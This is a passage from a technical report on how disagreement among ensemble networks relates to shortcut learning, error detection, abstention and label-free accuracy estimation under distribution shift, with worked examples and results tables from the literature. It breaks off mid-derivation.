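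The Waterbirds gain is less certain because the same ensemble score, 59.3%, also appears in the paper's table for the larger ResNet-50, where a single network scored higher, at 65.6%. The paper's description of the main experiment implies that the ensemble consisted of ResNet-18 networks, so a gain of about five points is more likely than a loss, but one of the tables may contain a mistake.

### Methods that target the shortcut

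Other methods improve worst-group accuracy much more than ensembling does, but they need some information about the groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average training loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over the weights θ: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Group DRO, which trains a network to minimize its loss on the worst-performing group, requires a group label for every training image. Sagawa and colleagues found that it initially did no better than ordinary training on CelebA, with worst-group accuracy at 41.1% for both. The networks were large enough to fit every training image, so even the worst group had almost no training loss left to reduce. Stopping training early prevented this, and group DRO then reached 88.3% worst-group accuracy and 91.8% average accuracy, compared with 25.0% and 94.6% for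 ordinary training.

A method called JTT does not need group labels for the training set. It trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first one misclassified. Those images will include many that contradict the shortcut. JTT still uses group labels in the validation set to choose its settings.

Last-layer retraining freezes every layer of a trained network except the last, which turns the network's features into a prediction. It then refits that layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This can work because, according to *HSFM* (2026), the failure often comes from the decision rule rather than a lack of useful features.

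A simple example shows why averaging can't replace refitting the last layer on balanced data. Suppose each network scores an image of a bird by adding the evidence from the bird to b times the evidence from the background, and predicts the correct class if the total is positive. On a mismatched image, let the evidence be +1 from the bird and −1 from the background, so the score is 1 − b. Three networks with b = 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 then score −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8. All three are wrong, and so is their average of −0.5. Refitting could reduce b to 0.5, which would give a score of +0.5 and the correct answer.

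The table compares worst-group accuracy. The JTT figures come from *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), the group DRO figures from Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopped networks, and the rest from Kenfack and colleagues.

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | Nowhere | 54.1% | 32.3% |
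| Ordinary ensemble | Nowhere | 59.3% | 37.2% |
| JTT | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| One network, last layer retrained | Held-out set | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Ensemble, last layers retrained | Held-out set | 90.0% | 90.3% |

The studies used different networks and training settings, so small differences between rows mean little. But in Kenfack and colleagues' own results, ensembling added only about 5 points on each dataset, while retraining the last layer of a single network added 33 points on Waterbirds and 57 on CelebA. Ensembling the retrained networks added another 1 to 3 points.

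Retraining the last layer helped less on CivilComments, a set of online comments that the models classified as toxic or not. Worst-group accuracy was 75.5% for a single model, 76.1% for an ensemble and 76.5% for a single model with a retrained last layer. Retraining also lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 85.7%, while ensembling raised it slightly.

Methods that target known groups can also fail when the makeup of those groups changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species in a minority group of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy fell noticeably for most existing methods, and by about 34.7% for one that had done very well on the original test set.

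Ordinary ensembling requires neither group labels nor knowledge of the shortcut, so it remains useful when either is missing. It is likely to help most with groups on which the networks make different mistakes. If the networks do badly on a group because they all rely on the same shortcut, an engineer could try training them to rely on different features.

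## Does disagreement identify the inputs on which a model will fail?

An ensemble that misclassifies a group can still be safe to use if its members disagree on that group's images, because a person can then check those predictions. This works only if disagreement is higher where the ensemble is wrong.

### Scoring disagreement on a single input

The usual score uses entropy, −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. With two classes, entropy ranges from 0 bits for a certain prediction to 1 bit for 50/50. The disagreement score is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' mean entropy:

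score = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

| Probability of "waterbird" from two members | Entropy of the average | Mean entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same average, but only the second pair disagrees. In the last row, the score is zero whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird.

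Abe and colleagues show that this score equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the members' predictions to the ensemble's. It is therefore the standard recipe's measure divided by the number of members. It is also called mutual information, Jensen–Shannon divergence or BALD.

Researchers often treat the mean entropy as noise in the outcome and the score as epistemic uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues object that the mean entropy also includes any ignorance that all the members share. If five networks have learned too little to tell two species apart and all predict 50/50, the score is 0 even though more data would reduce their uncertainty.

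The score is also higher for conflict than for ignorance. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin and considers every bias equally likely. The score for the next toss is 0.28 bits. If they are instead sure that the coin always lands the same way up but don't know which way, the score is 1 bit. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) use a coin like this in *Trust Me, I Know the Way* to ask which state should count as the most uncertain. They note that a classical Bayesian would choose the one in which every bias is equally likely.

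### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Disagreement between models could be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, or to detect errors. When a digit classifier receives a letter, the input is unfamiliar and every possible answer is wrong. But a network may correctly classify a slightly darkened photograph even though its training data contained none, and it may misclassify a familiar kind of bird photograph because the bird is hard to see.

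For either target, the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For errors, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Suppose two wrong answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

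AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't measure what fraction of warnings will be false alarms. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the model is wrong on 20% of inputs, two thirds of the flagged answers are errors. If it is wrong on 1%, only about 7% are.

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) tested both targets on the same ensemble. They trained five networks to predict the air pressure and friction on a car's surface, which engineers otherwise compute with slow simulations. All the training cars were fastbacks. The test set had 100 fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estates. A notchback's rear is fairly similar to a fastback's, while an estate's is much blunter.

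The spread of the members' predictions was moderately good at locating errors within a car. Its rank correlation with the actual error was about 0.55 for all three body styles. The average spread detected unfamiliar cars with an AUROC of 0.88 for estates but only 0.56 for notchbacks, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Missing the notchbacks did little harm in this case, because the pressure error was only 4% higher on them than on fastbacks. It was 35% higher on estates.

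### Does disagreement add to a single network's uncertainty?

A single network is also less confident on some inputs than on others. An ensemble's disagreement is worth the extra computation as a warning only if it adds information beyond the single network's confidence.

Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as U = 1 − Σ p(y)², which is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.5 for 50/50. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

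U(ensemble) = variance among members + members' mean U

If two members give "waterbird" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.42, the sum of the variance between members (0.08) and their mean uncertainty, or mean U (0.34). If unfamiliar images make the members disagree more, the variance should be higher on shifted data even among images with the same mean U.

The variance rose on shifted data overall, but among images with the same mean U, it was nearly the same on familiar and shifted data. In most cases, the differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. A few increases were larger, such as for one network design on very noisy images, but there was no consistent pattern across designs and datasets.

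A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the variance is 0.01 on images that are easy for the members and 0.08 on images that are hard for them, whether the images are familiar or shifted. If 10% of familiar images and 40% of shifted images are hard, the average variance rises from 0.017 to 0.038. Disagreement more than doubles under the shift, but only because more images are hard for each member.

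This isn't true of every method. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, to 25 points between 0 and 5. Its variance was much higher between −5 and 0, where it had no data, than between 0 and 5, even at the same noise level. They therefore advise caution about using ensembles to separate epistemic uncertainty from noise.

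The test doesn't show whether disagreement can be used to find errors. Among images with the same mean U, predictions could still be wrong more often on those with more disagreement. The result also may not extend to new kinds of object, because all the shifted datasets contained the same classes as the training data.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a clearer advantage for disagreement in language models. They wanted to find where in a text a model predicts poorly because it is missing something, not because the text is unpredictable. Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word, so they used a stronger model's predictions instead and measured how far the smaller models diverged from them. They fitted a straight line to predict this divergence from either the ensemble's spread or one member's entropy. The table gives R², the share of the variation each line explained, for the largest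 models tested in each family.

| Models | Parameters | Spread | Entropy of one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| DataDecide C4 | 598 million | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 14 billion | 0.54 | 0.10 |

In the researchers' own much smaller models, entropy did better at every size. The results also depend on the stronger model, because if it makes the same mistake as the smaller ones, the divergence is small and the mistake isn't counted. This is a particular concern for Qwen, where the stronger model is a larger Qwen2.5.

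The contrast with the image results may arise partly because many sentences have several good continuations. A language model can therefore have high entropy even when its predicted probabilities are correct, and the members of an ensemble will agree on the high entropy. Most photographs in CIFAR-10 have one clear label, so uncertainty about them is more likely to reflect the network's own limits.

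### When a shortcut causes disagreement

Wimmer and colleagues used handwritten digits to test how shortcuts affect disagreement. They grouped the digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and trained ensembles of three small networks. They coloured 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images red, green or blue according to class. In some training sets they coloured the whole image, and in others only a single pixel in the top left corner. The main test images were uncoloured zeros, a digit that none of the networks had seen.

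When all the training images were coloured, the ensemble members gave confident but conflicting answers on nearly all the zeros. They also disagreed strongly when 95% of the training images were coloured. When none were coloured, the scores varied widely and few zeros produced full disagreement. Disagreement therefore gave the weakest warning in the ensembles that had learned the digits best. Ensembles trained without colour correctly classified 97% of uncoloured images of the digits 1–9, compared with 41% for those trained only on coloured images.

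A likely reason is that the test images lack the feature the networks rely on. Training determines what a colour-based network predicts for red, green and blue images, but not for uncoloured ones, so the networks can give different answers by chance.

The single pixel had a weaker effect. When only half the training images had it, the scores were similar to those without a shortcut. When every training image had it, the members disagreed at first but agreed more in later epochs (passes through the training data). Wimmer and colleagues call this "a sort of model collapse" and don't establish its cause. They point out that a shortcut need not make the members disagree if they all learn the same rule from it.

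The bird task is harder than this test, because the misleading feature is present and points to the wrong class. The equivalent would be a 5 coloured red. Three networks that rely on colour would probably all put it in the class 1–3 with high confidence. The experiment didn't include such images, so it shows that disagreement can reveal a missing shortcut feature but not that it can reveal a misleading one.

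### Declining to answer

The simplest use of the score is to answer only when it is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, lowers selective error.

The three five-member ensembles from the start of the report show how much the ability of disagreement to identify failures depends on whether members make the same mistakes. In the first ensemble, each member errs independently on 20% of inputs. The other two classify birds on a test set in which half the images are mismatched. Each cell gives coverage first, then selective error.

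| The ensemble answers if | Independent errors | Three use the background, two the bird | All use the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any majority agrees | 100%, 5.8% | 100%, 50% | 100%, 50% |
| At least four agree | 74%, 0.9% | 50%, 0% | 100%, 50% |
| All five agree | 33%, 0.1% | 50%, 0% | 100%, 50% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse an error is than a referral. If an error is ten times as bad as referring the input to a person, the system should answer whenever the chance of error is below 10%. In the ensemble with independent errors, the majority is wrong on 20% of three-to-two votes and 1.5% of four-to-one votes, so the system should refer only the three-to-two votes. If an error is a hundred times as bad, the system should refer the four-to-one votes too.

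An engineer needs labelled data to find these error rates, and they can change after a shift. In the car study, the pressure error was 35% higher on estates than on fastbacks, but the members' spread was only 11% higher. A threshold chosen on fastbacks would therefore let through larger errors on estates. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can't correct this, because it changes the scores for both body styles by the same factor. Tangsali and colleagues also estimated the effect of sending the cars with the most uncertain predictions back to the slow simulation, and found that it reduced the error on the remaining cars only modestly.

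*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) uses a statistical test instead of a hand-picked threshold. The ensemble answers only if its vote between the two leading classes is too one-sided to be plausibly due to chance. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, a nine-to-one vote passes (p = 0.02), but an eight-to-two vote doesn't (p = 0.11). Even a unanimous vote of five models fails (p = 0.06).

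The test limits how often two such ensembles, trained separately, give different answers to the same input. This protects people from decisions that depend on the random seed, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. If 95% of training runs on the bird task produce a network that follows the background, about 91% of ten-member ensembles will pass the test on a mismatched image and give the wrong answer.

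### Abstention can widen the gap between groups

Abstaining on uncertain inputs usually raises average accuracy, but it can lower accuracy for a group on which the model already performs poorly. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied this on five datasets with known spurious correlations. They measured uncertainty using the confidence of single networks and Monte Carlo dropout, not deep ensembles.

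Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the networks abstained more. But accuracy on the worst group fell on CelebA, and it sometimes rose and sometimes fell on Waterbirds and two other datasets. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering only the half of the inputs on which the networks were most confident raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst group.

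To explain this, Jones and colleagues look at the margin, which is the network's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Suppose the margins of two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1.5 for the majority and −0.5 for the minority. Without abstention, accuracy is 93% for the majority and 31% for the minority. If the network answers only when its confidence is at least 1, the majority's accuracy rises to 99%, but the minority's falls to 18%. On the minority, the network's confident answers are wrong more often than its less confident ones, so removing the less confident ones lowers accuracy.

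In one of the datasets, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead. It then does worst on patients who have the condition but no tube, and these patients may not have been diagnosed yet.

Jones and colleagues found a remedy in group DRO, which needs group labels during training. Networks trained this way already had similar accuracy across groups, and abstention raised accuracy for every group.

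Using disagreement between ensemble members could avoid the problem if the members disagree often on the minority group, but then that group gets fewer automatic answers. In the mixed bird ensemble, requiring four members to agree removes every error by referring every mismatched image to a person. If the same happened with patients, everyone in the minority group would have to wait for a human decision.

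### Asking for help

Some systems have to act repeatedly, and a single bad action can change everything that follows. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a system that imitates a human demonstrator and asks for help when plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. It works as follows:

1. Weight each candidate model by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's past actions, and keep the models with enough weight to be plausible.
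2. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability, and ask the demonstrator with the probability left over.

Suppose there are two actions and two plausible models, which give them probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). The lowest probabilities for the two actions are 0.6 and 0.1, which sum to 0.7, so the system asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. If the models give probability 1 to different actions, it always asks. If both models give each action a probability of 0.5, it never asks and picks an action at random, as the demonstrator would.

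The safety guarantee assumes that one of the candidate models describes the demonstrator correctly. As long as that model remains in the plausible set, the lowest probability in the set for an action can't exceed the demonstrator's own, so the system never acts alone in a way the demonstrator never would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda extend this to whole sequences of events and show that requests for help become rarer as the system learns.

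There is no reason to expect that one of a deep ensemble's few members is correct. If all five rely on the background in the bird task, the lowest probability that any of them assigns to the wrong answer is still close to 1, so the system never makes a query. Adding many more candidates makes it more plausible that one is correct, but it also takes more computation and may require more queries to rule out the wrong ones.

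### Choosing which inputs to label

An engineer can also use disagreement to choose which new examples to label, a practice called active learning. Labelling a photograph that is too blurry for anyone to classify is unlikely to improve the networks much. But when two networks confidently give different answers, the label will contradict at least one of them. The disagreement score subtracts the members' mean entropy in order to favour this second kind of example. On the bird task, labelling a few images on which the members disagree could show which members use the background.

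If all the members share the shortcut, this method will not select the images that would expose it. Labelling some inputs at random, including ones on which the members agree, guards against this. If the members are all wrong on 5% of inputs, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one such error. If they are all wrong on 1%, the chance is 63%.

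## Can disagreement estimate the error rate without labels?

An engineer who moves a classifier to a new hospital usually has plenty of images from that hospital but few labels for them. Without labels, the engineer can still measure how often models disagree on those images. That rate might show how often the classifier is wrong, even if disagreement misses some individual failures.

According to Jiang and colleagues, Nakkiran and Bansal noticed in 2020 that two networks trained on separate samples from the same source disagree at about the same rate as a single network errs. Jiang and colleagues found nearly as close a match for pairs trained on the same images with different seeds. When trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, networks that started from different weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images. Networks trained on separate samples had an average error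 of 34.1% and disagreed on 35.4%.

Disagreement also tracked fairly small differences in error between networks of different widths, depths and batch sizes. The share of the variation in error that it explained (R²) was generally above 0.85. Part of this came from comparing networks trained with altered copies of the images to networks trained without them. Within either group, R² was around 0.7.

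### Why the two rates match

Nakkiran and Bansal found many images on which networks disagree more often than they err, and many others on which the reverse is true. The disagreement and error rates match because these differences cancel over the whole test set. This rules out the simple explanation that every image is either so easy that all networks get it right or so hard that each network guesses at random. If that were so, the two rates would be equal on every image, because with ten classes two random guesses differ 90% of the time and a random guess is wrong 90% of the time.

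Jiang and colleagues trace this cancellation to calibration. They treat the share of training runs that choose a class as the ensemble's confidence in that class, so the ensemble is calibrated if a class chosen by 90% of runs is correct 90% of the time. With two classes, A and B, their proof goes as follows:

1. Group the images by the share q of training runs that choose A.
2. Draw two networks at random. They disagree if one chooses A and the other B, which has probability 2q(1 − q).
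3. Let r be the share of images in the group for which A is correct. A random network errs by choosing B when A is correct or A when B is correct, which has probability r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q.
4. If the ensemble is calibrated, r equals q, and the error is also 2q(1 − q).
5. The two rates are then equal in every group, so they are equal overall.

Suppose 90% of training runs choose A on every image in a group. Two networks disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of these images, whatever the labels are. The error depends on how often A is correct:

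| A is correct on | Disagreement rate | Average error of one network | Error of a large ensemble's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of images | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| 90% of images | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| 60% of images | 18% | 42% | 40% |

The middle row is the calibrated case. If a distribution shift does not change the votes but makes A correct only 60% of the time, the error rises to 42% while the disagreement rate stays at 18%. In general, the error exceeds the disagreement rate by (2q − 1)(q − r), so disagreement underestimates the error whenever the majority answer's probability of being correct, r, is lower than its share of the votes, q.

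The last column shows that disagreement estimates the error of a single network, not of the ensemble. In the calibrated case, someone who used disagreement to estimate the ensemble's error would overestimate it, by 8 points in this example.

The disagreement rate can approximate the error rate even when the ensemble is imperfectly calibrated. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rates is never larger than a measure of the ensemble's calibration error, averaged over all classes. For the CIFAR-10 networks with different initial weights, this limit was 9.8 percentage points and the actual gap was 3.0. They note that their theory doesn't explain why a single pair of networks gives a good estimate, since the proof is about the average over many training runs.

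### The circularity problem

Checking calibration on new data requires labels, which the estimate is meant to avoid. Kirsch and Gal (2022) call the approach circular for this reason in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, and Jiang and colleagues added the caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the note.

Kirsch and Gal also simplify the theory. If an ensemble gives each class k a share qₖ of its votes, the expected disagreement rate on an input is 1 − Σ qₖ². This is also a random member's expected error if the vote shares were the true probabilities. The disagreement rate is therefore an estimate of error based on the model's own predictions, and the theorem amounts to the claim that this estimate is correct when the model is calibrated. One could also do this with a single network by drawing two answers at random from its predicted probabilities and counting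 how often they differ.

Kirsch and Gal found that deep ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more, even on familiar data. An ensemble calibrated on the original data may therefore not stay calibrated after a shift. The estimate is then least reliable where disagreement is highest, which is where an engineer would most want to use it.

Under some shifts, the disagreement rate still roughly matches the error rate. Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, which has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained networks on one kind of picture and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the two rates stayed close in nine of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were moving from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches, and from sketches to photographs. An engineer could not have identified these exceptions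 from the unlabelled pictures alone.

### Fitting a line to agreement

A second method drops the assumption that disagreement equals error. It starts from the trend line between original and shifted accuracy that defines effective robustness. Fitting such a line normally takes labels from the new source. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the agreement between pairs of networks often follows almost the same line, which anyone can fit without those labels. The simplest version of their estimator, ALine-S, works like this:

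1. Collect several networks and measure each one's accuracy on labelled data from the original source.
2. For every pair, measure how often the two networks agree on the original data and on the unlabelled shifted data.
3. Transform all these rates with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and makes the trend straighter.
4. Fit a line to the pairs: Φ⁻¹(agreement on shifted data) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on original data) + b.
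5. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they don't, the estimate is unlikely to be accurate.
6. Put each network's original accuracy into the same line: estimated accuracy on shifted data = Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b).

On CIFAR-10.1, for example, the agreement line had a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a transformed accuracy of 1.645. The agreement line turns this into 1.205, or an estimated accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to the true accuracies had a = 0.842 and b = −0.216, and gives 87.9%.

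ALine-D, the more accurate version, also uses how often each particular network agrees with the others on the shifted data. Write z for a transformed accuracy and g for a transformed agreement. For each pair of networks, the method assumes

average z on shifted data = g on shifted data + a · (average z on original data − g on original data)

Everything on the right-hand side is known, so three or more networks give enough equations to solve for each network's accuracy on the shifted data.

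The method can combine networks of different architectures in one fit, and their agreement doesn't have to equal their accuracy. It can also use checkpoints from a single training run, with which Baek and colleagues estimated accuracy to within an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. However, the agreement and accuracy lines seemed to match only for neural networks. For random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other kinds of model, the two lines had different slopes or intercepts.

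### Comparison with confidence

The main competing methods use the confidence of a single network, so they need no ensemble. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes two. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses labelled data from the original source to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of predictions above it equals the network's accuracy. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of predictions above the same threshold. For a network that is 90% accurate, 90% of its original predictions lie above the threshold. If only 75% of its predictions on new images do, its estimated accuracy on those images is 75%. Difference of confidences subtracts the fall in average confidence from the original accuracy. If the same network's average confidence falls from 92% to 80%, its estimated accuracy is 78%.

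Baek and colleagues compared ALine with these methods on a large collection of networks. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points. The last column gives the error when the agreement rate itself is used as the accuracy estimate.

| Shifted data | ALine-D | ATC | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another new test set | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
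| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with added fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

On the first five datasets, where the points lie close to a line, ATC, which uses a single network's confidence, did almost as well as ALine-D, which uses a collection of models. ALine-D had a clearer advantage on networks with low accuracy, for which ATC was often far off. Agreement alone did much worse than either.

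The method fails on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where accuracy on the original data barely predicts accuracy on the shifted data. Agreement isn't linear there either, with an R² of 0.23 on Camelyon17 and 0.42 on iWildCam. An engineer could check this without labels and know not to trust the estimate. Baek and colleagues consider this check the method's main advantage, since ATC has no equivalent. They also write that ALine-D beats earlier methods even on these datasets, but on iWildCam the network's average confidence was slightly closer, with an error of 4.46 points.

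Confidence-based estimates also have weaknesses. Deng and colleagues found that ATC and difference of confidences worked well on CIFAR-10 and corrupted ImageNet images but less well, for some architectures, on photographs of bird species and on ImageNet-3D. Putting most images into a few classes suggests that a network is failing, but the network can still be confident. Measures that also score higher when predictions are spread across the classes generally did better, though they may struggle when the true classes are very unequal in size.

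### When does the line appear?

Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, studied a two-layer network simple enough to analyze exactly. Its first layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the second. The inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the distribution shift changes how their components vary together. The model predicts numbers, so disagreement is the average squared difference between two predictions.

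They varied the number of random features in the first layer and tested whether disagreement on the shifted data was a linear function of disagreement on the original data. The relationship was exactly linear when the model had more features than training examples, training used no penalty on large weights, and the two models had different random features. With a penalty on the weights, it was only approximately linear. It was not linear when the model had fewer features than examples, or when the two models shared their random features and differed only in their training data.

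When disagreement did follow a line, the line had the same slope as the one for error, but its intercept could differ. The estimator takes both its slope and its intercept from the disagreement line. If error on the shifted data is 1.5 times the original error plus 0.1, and disagreement is 1.5 times the original disagreement, the estimate will be too low by 0.1 for every model, even though the disagreement points fit their line perfectly.

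Lee and colleagues then trained these simple models on real images. Disagreement followed a line on corrupted CIFAR-10, corrupted Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet) and Camelyon17, but error showed no clear line on corrupted Tiny ImageNet or Camelyon17. Their explanation is that the relationship between images and labels can change under a shift, and disagreement can't reflect this because it doesn't depend on the labels.

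This weakens the check in step 5. In the deep networks that Baek and colleagues tested, agreement stopped being linear when accuracy did, so a bad fit gave a warning. In the simple models, the fit could look good while the estimate was wrong. The same could happen with deep networks on the bird task. If they all rely on the background, they will agree about as often on mismatched images as on matching ones. The fitted line will then predict no loss of accuracy, even though they will misclassify nearly every mismatched image. ATC would fail too, because the networks will be just as confident on those images.

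Calibration also matters for the line, although the method doesn't formally assume it. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) compared 19 networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As the networks' calibration error grew, the linear relationships for both agreement and accuracy weakened.

The researchers' main idea was to compare the networks' full probabilities, because counting different top choices treats two networks as agreeing even if one gives their shared top choice 99% and the other gives it 20%. Measuring disagreement this way, with the Hellinger distance, gave the best estimates on 17 of 22 corrupted datasets. But these were the only 22, of the 180 the researchers started with, on which every measure of disagreement in the study followed a line closely (R² above 0.95), and most of them had mild corruption. Over all the corrupted versions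 of CIFAR-10, counting different top choices had a lower median error than the Hellinger distance.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

Most current systems start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, which engineers fine-tune for a task. Fine-tuned copies of one model may stay too similar for their disagreement to be informative. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways to make them differ: giving each copy a new random output layer, a different order of the training data, or a different random tenth of the data.

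For image classifiers built on CLIP, agreement followed a straight line in all three cases, but the line matched the one for accuracy only with random output layers. Copies that differed in data order or data sample agreed almost as often on shifted data as on the original, so their line underestimated the loss of accuracy. Language models showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true score, so an estimate of 55% when the true score is 50% counts as a 10% error.

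| Source of difference | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (CLIP) | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence inference (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random output layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Data sample | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

GPT-2 and OPT models produced the language results. The question-answering models had trained on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about passages of text.

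By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that when networks were trained from scratch, varying the initial weights worked about as well as varying the data order. Long training gives networks time to become different whatever the source of randomness, but light fine-tuning doesn't. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that the source of randomness mattered less when fine-tuning changed all the weights than when it changed only the output layer.

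Combining different language models also worked. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and related models fell on a single line for accuracy, and their agreement followed nearly the same line. With these models, ALine-D's error was 3.6% on both the Reddit and Amazon questions, compared with 19.1% and 24.4% for ATC. ATC did better on a set of new Wikipedia questions and on ImageNetV2. The comparison also left out shifts where agreement didn't fit a line well, since the method isn't recommended for them.

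The method wasn't reliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning, which is a serious limitation because many people now use language models just by prompting them. The tests also covered classification and short answers but not long text, where agreement between models is harder to define.

### Tests on a wider range of shifts

Much of the earlier evidence came from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, often with artificial corruptions. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, with changes in artistic style, background, camera location and the people photographed. Its test sets include the worst groups of Waterbirds and CelebA. The paper compares ten estimators, including ATC, difference of confidences and agreement-on-the-line.

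Most of the estimators did well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. Yu and colleagues measured success by rank correlation, which measures only whether models with higher estimated accuracy are more accurate. An estimator that fails this test is worse than one that is a few points off, because an engineer couldn't even use it to choose between models.

Baek and colleagues got better results, with accurate estimates for satellite images and new ImageNet photographs. The models may explain part of the difference. For many of the natural shifts, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned networks with several kinds of pretraining, and image models with different pretraining can fall on different accuracy lines. But engineers who choose among off-the-shelf models also face a mix of pretraining.

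*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates based only on the evaluated model become unreliable under distribution shift because its predictions are biased, and adds a foundation model as a guide. This should help when the foundation model makes different mistakes, but models from different developers often make the same ones.

A small labelled sample avoids the problem. In the worked example, where the error had risen to 42% while disagreement stayed at 18%, labelling 100 random images would give an estimate with a standard error of about 5 points, small enough to reveal the change easily. Detecting small changes takes more labels. At an error rate of 18%, reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 1,500. If no labels are available, an upper bound on the error may be a more realistic goal than an exact estimate, and some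 researchers have tried to get one by training a second model to disagree with the first as much as possible.

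## Can a model trained to disagree bound the error or detect a decline?

Networks that differ only in their random seed disagree by chance, and they agree if they all learn the same shortcut. An engineer can instead train a second model, the critic, to match the deployed model's predictions on data from the original source and contradict them on as many new, unlabelled inputs as possible. If the critic succeeds, at least two rules fit the original data, and the deployed model may have learned the wrong one.

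Pairs of ordinary models can be used to estimate the actual error, but the estimate can be too low. A critic, meaning a model trained to disagree, can provide an upper bound on the error because it is trained to find a bad case.

### From a critic to a bound

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, define the disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers as their disagreement rate on the new (target) data minus their disagreement rate on the original (source) data. They derive the bound as follows:

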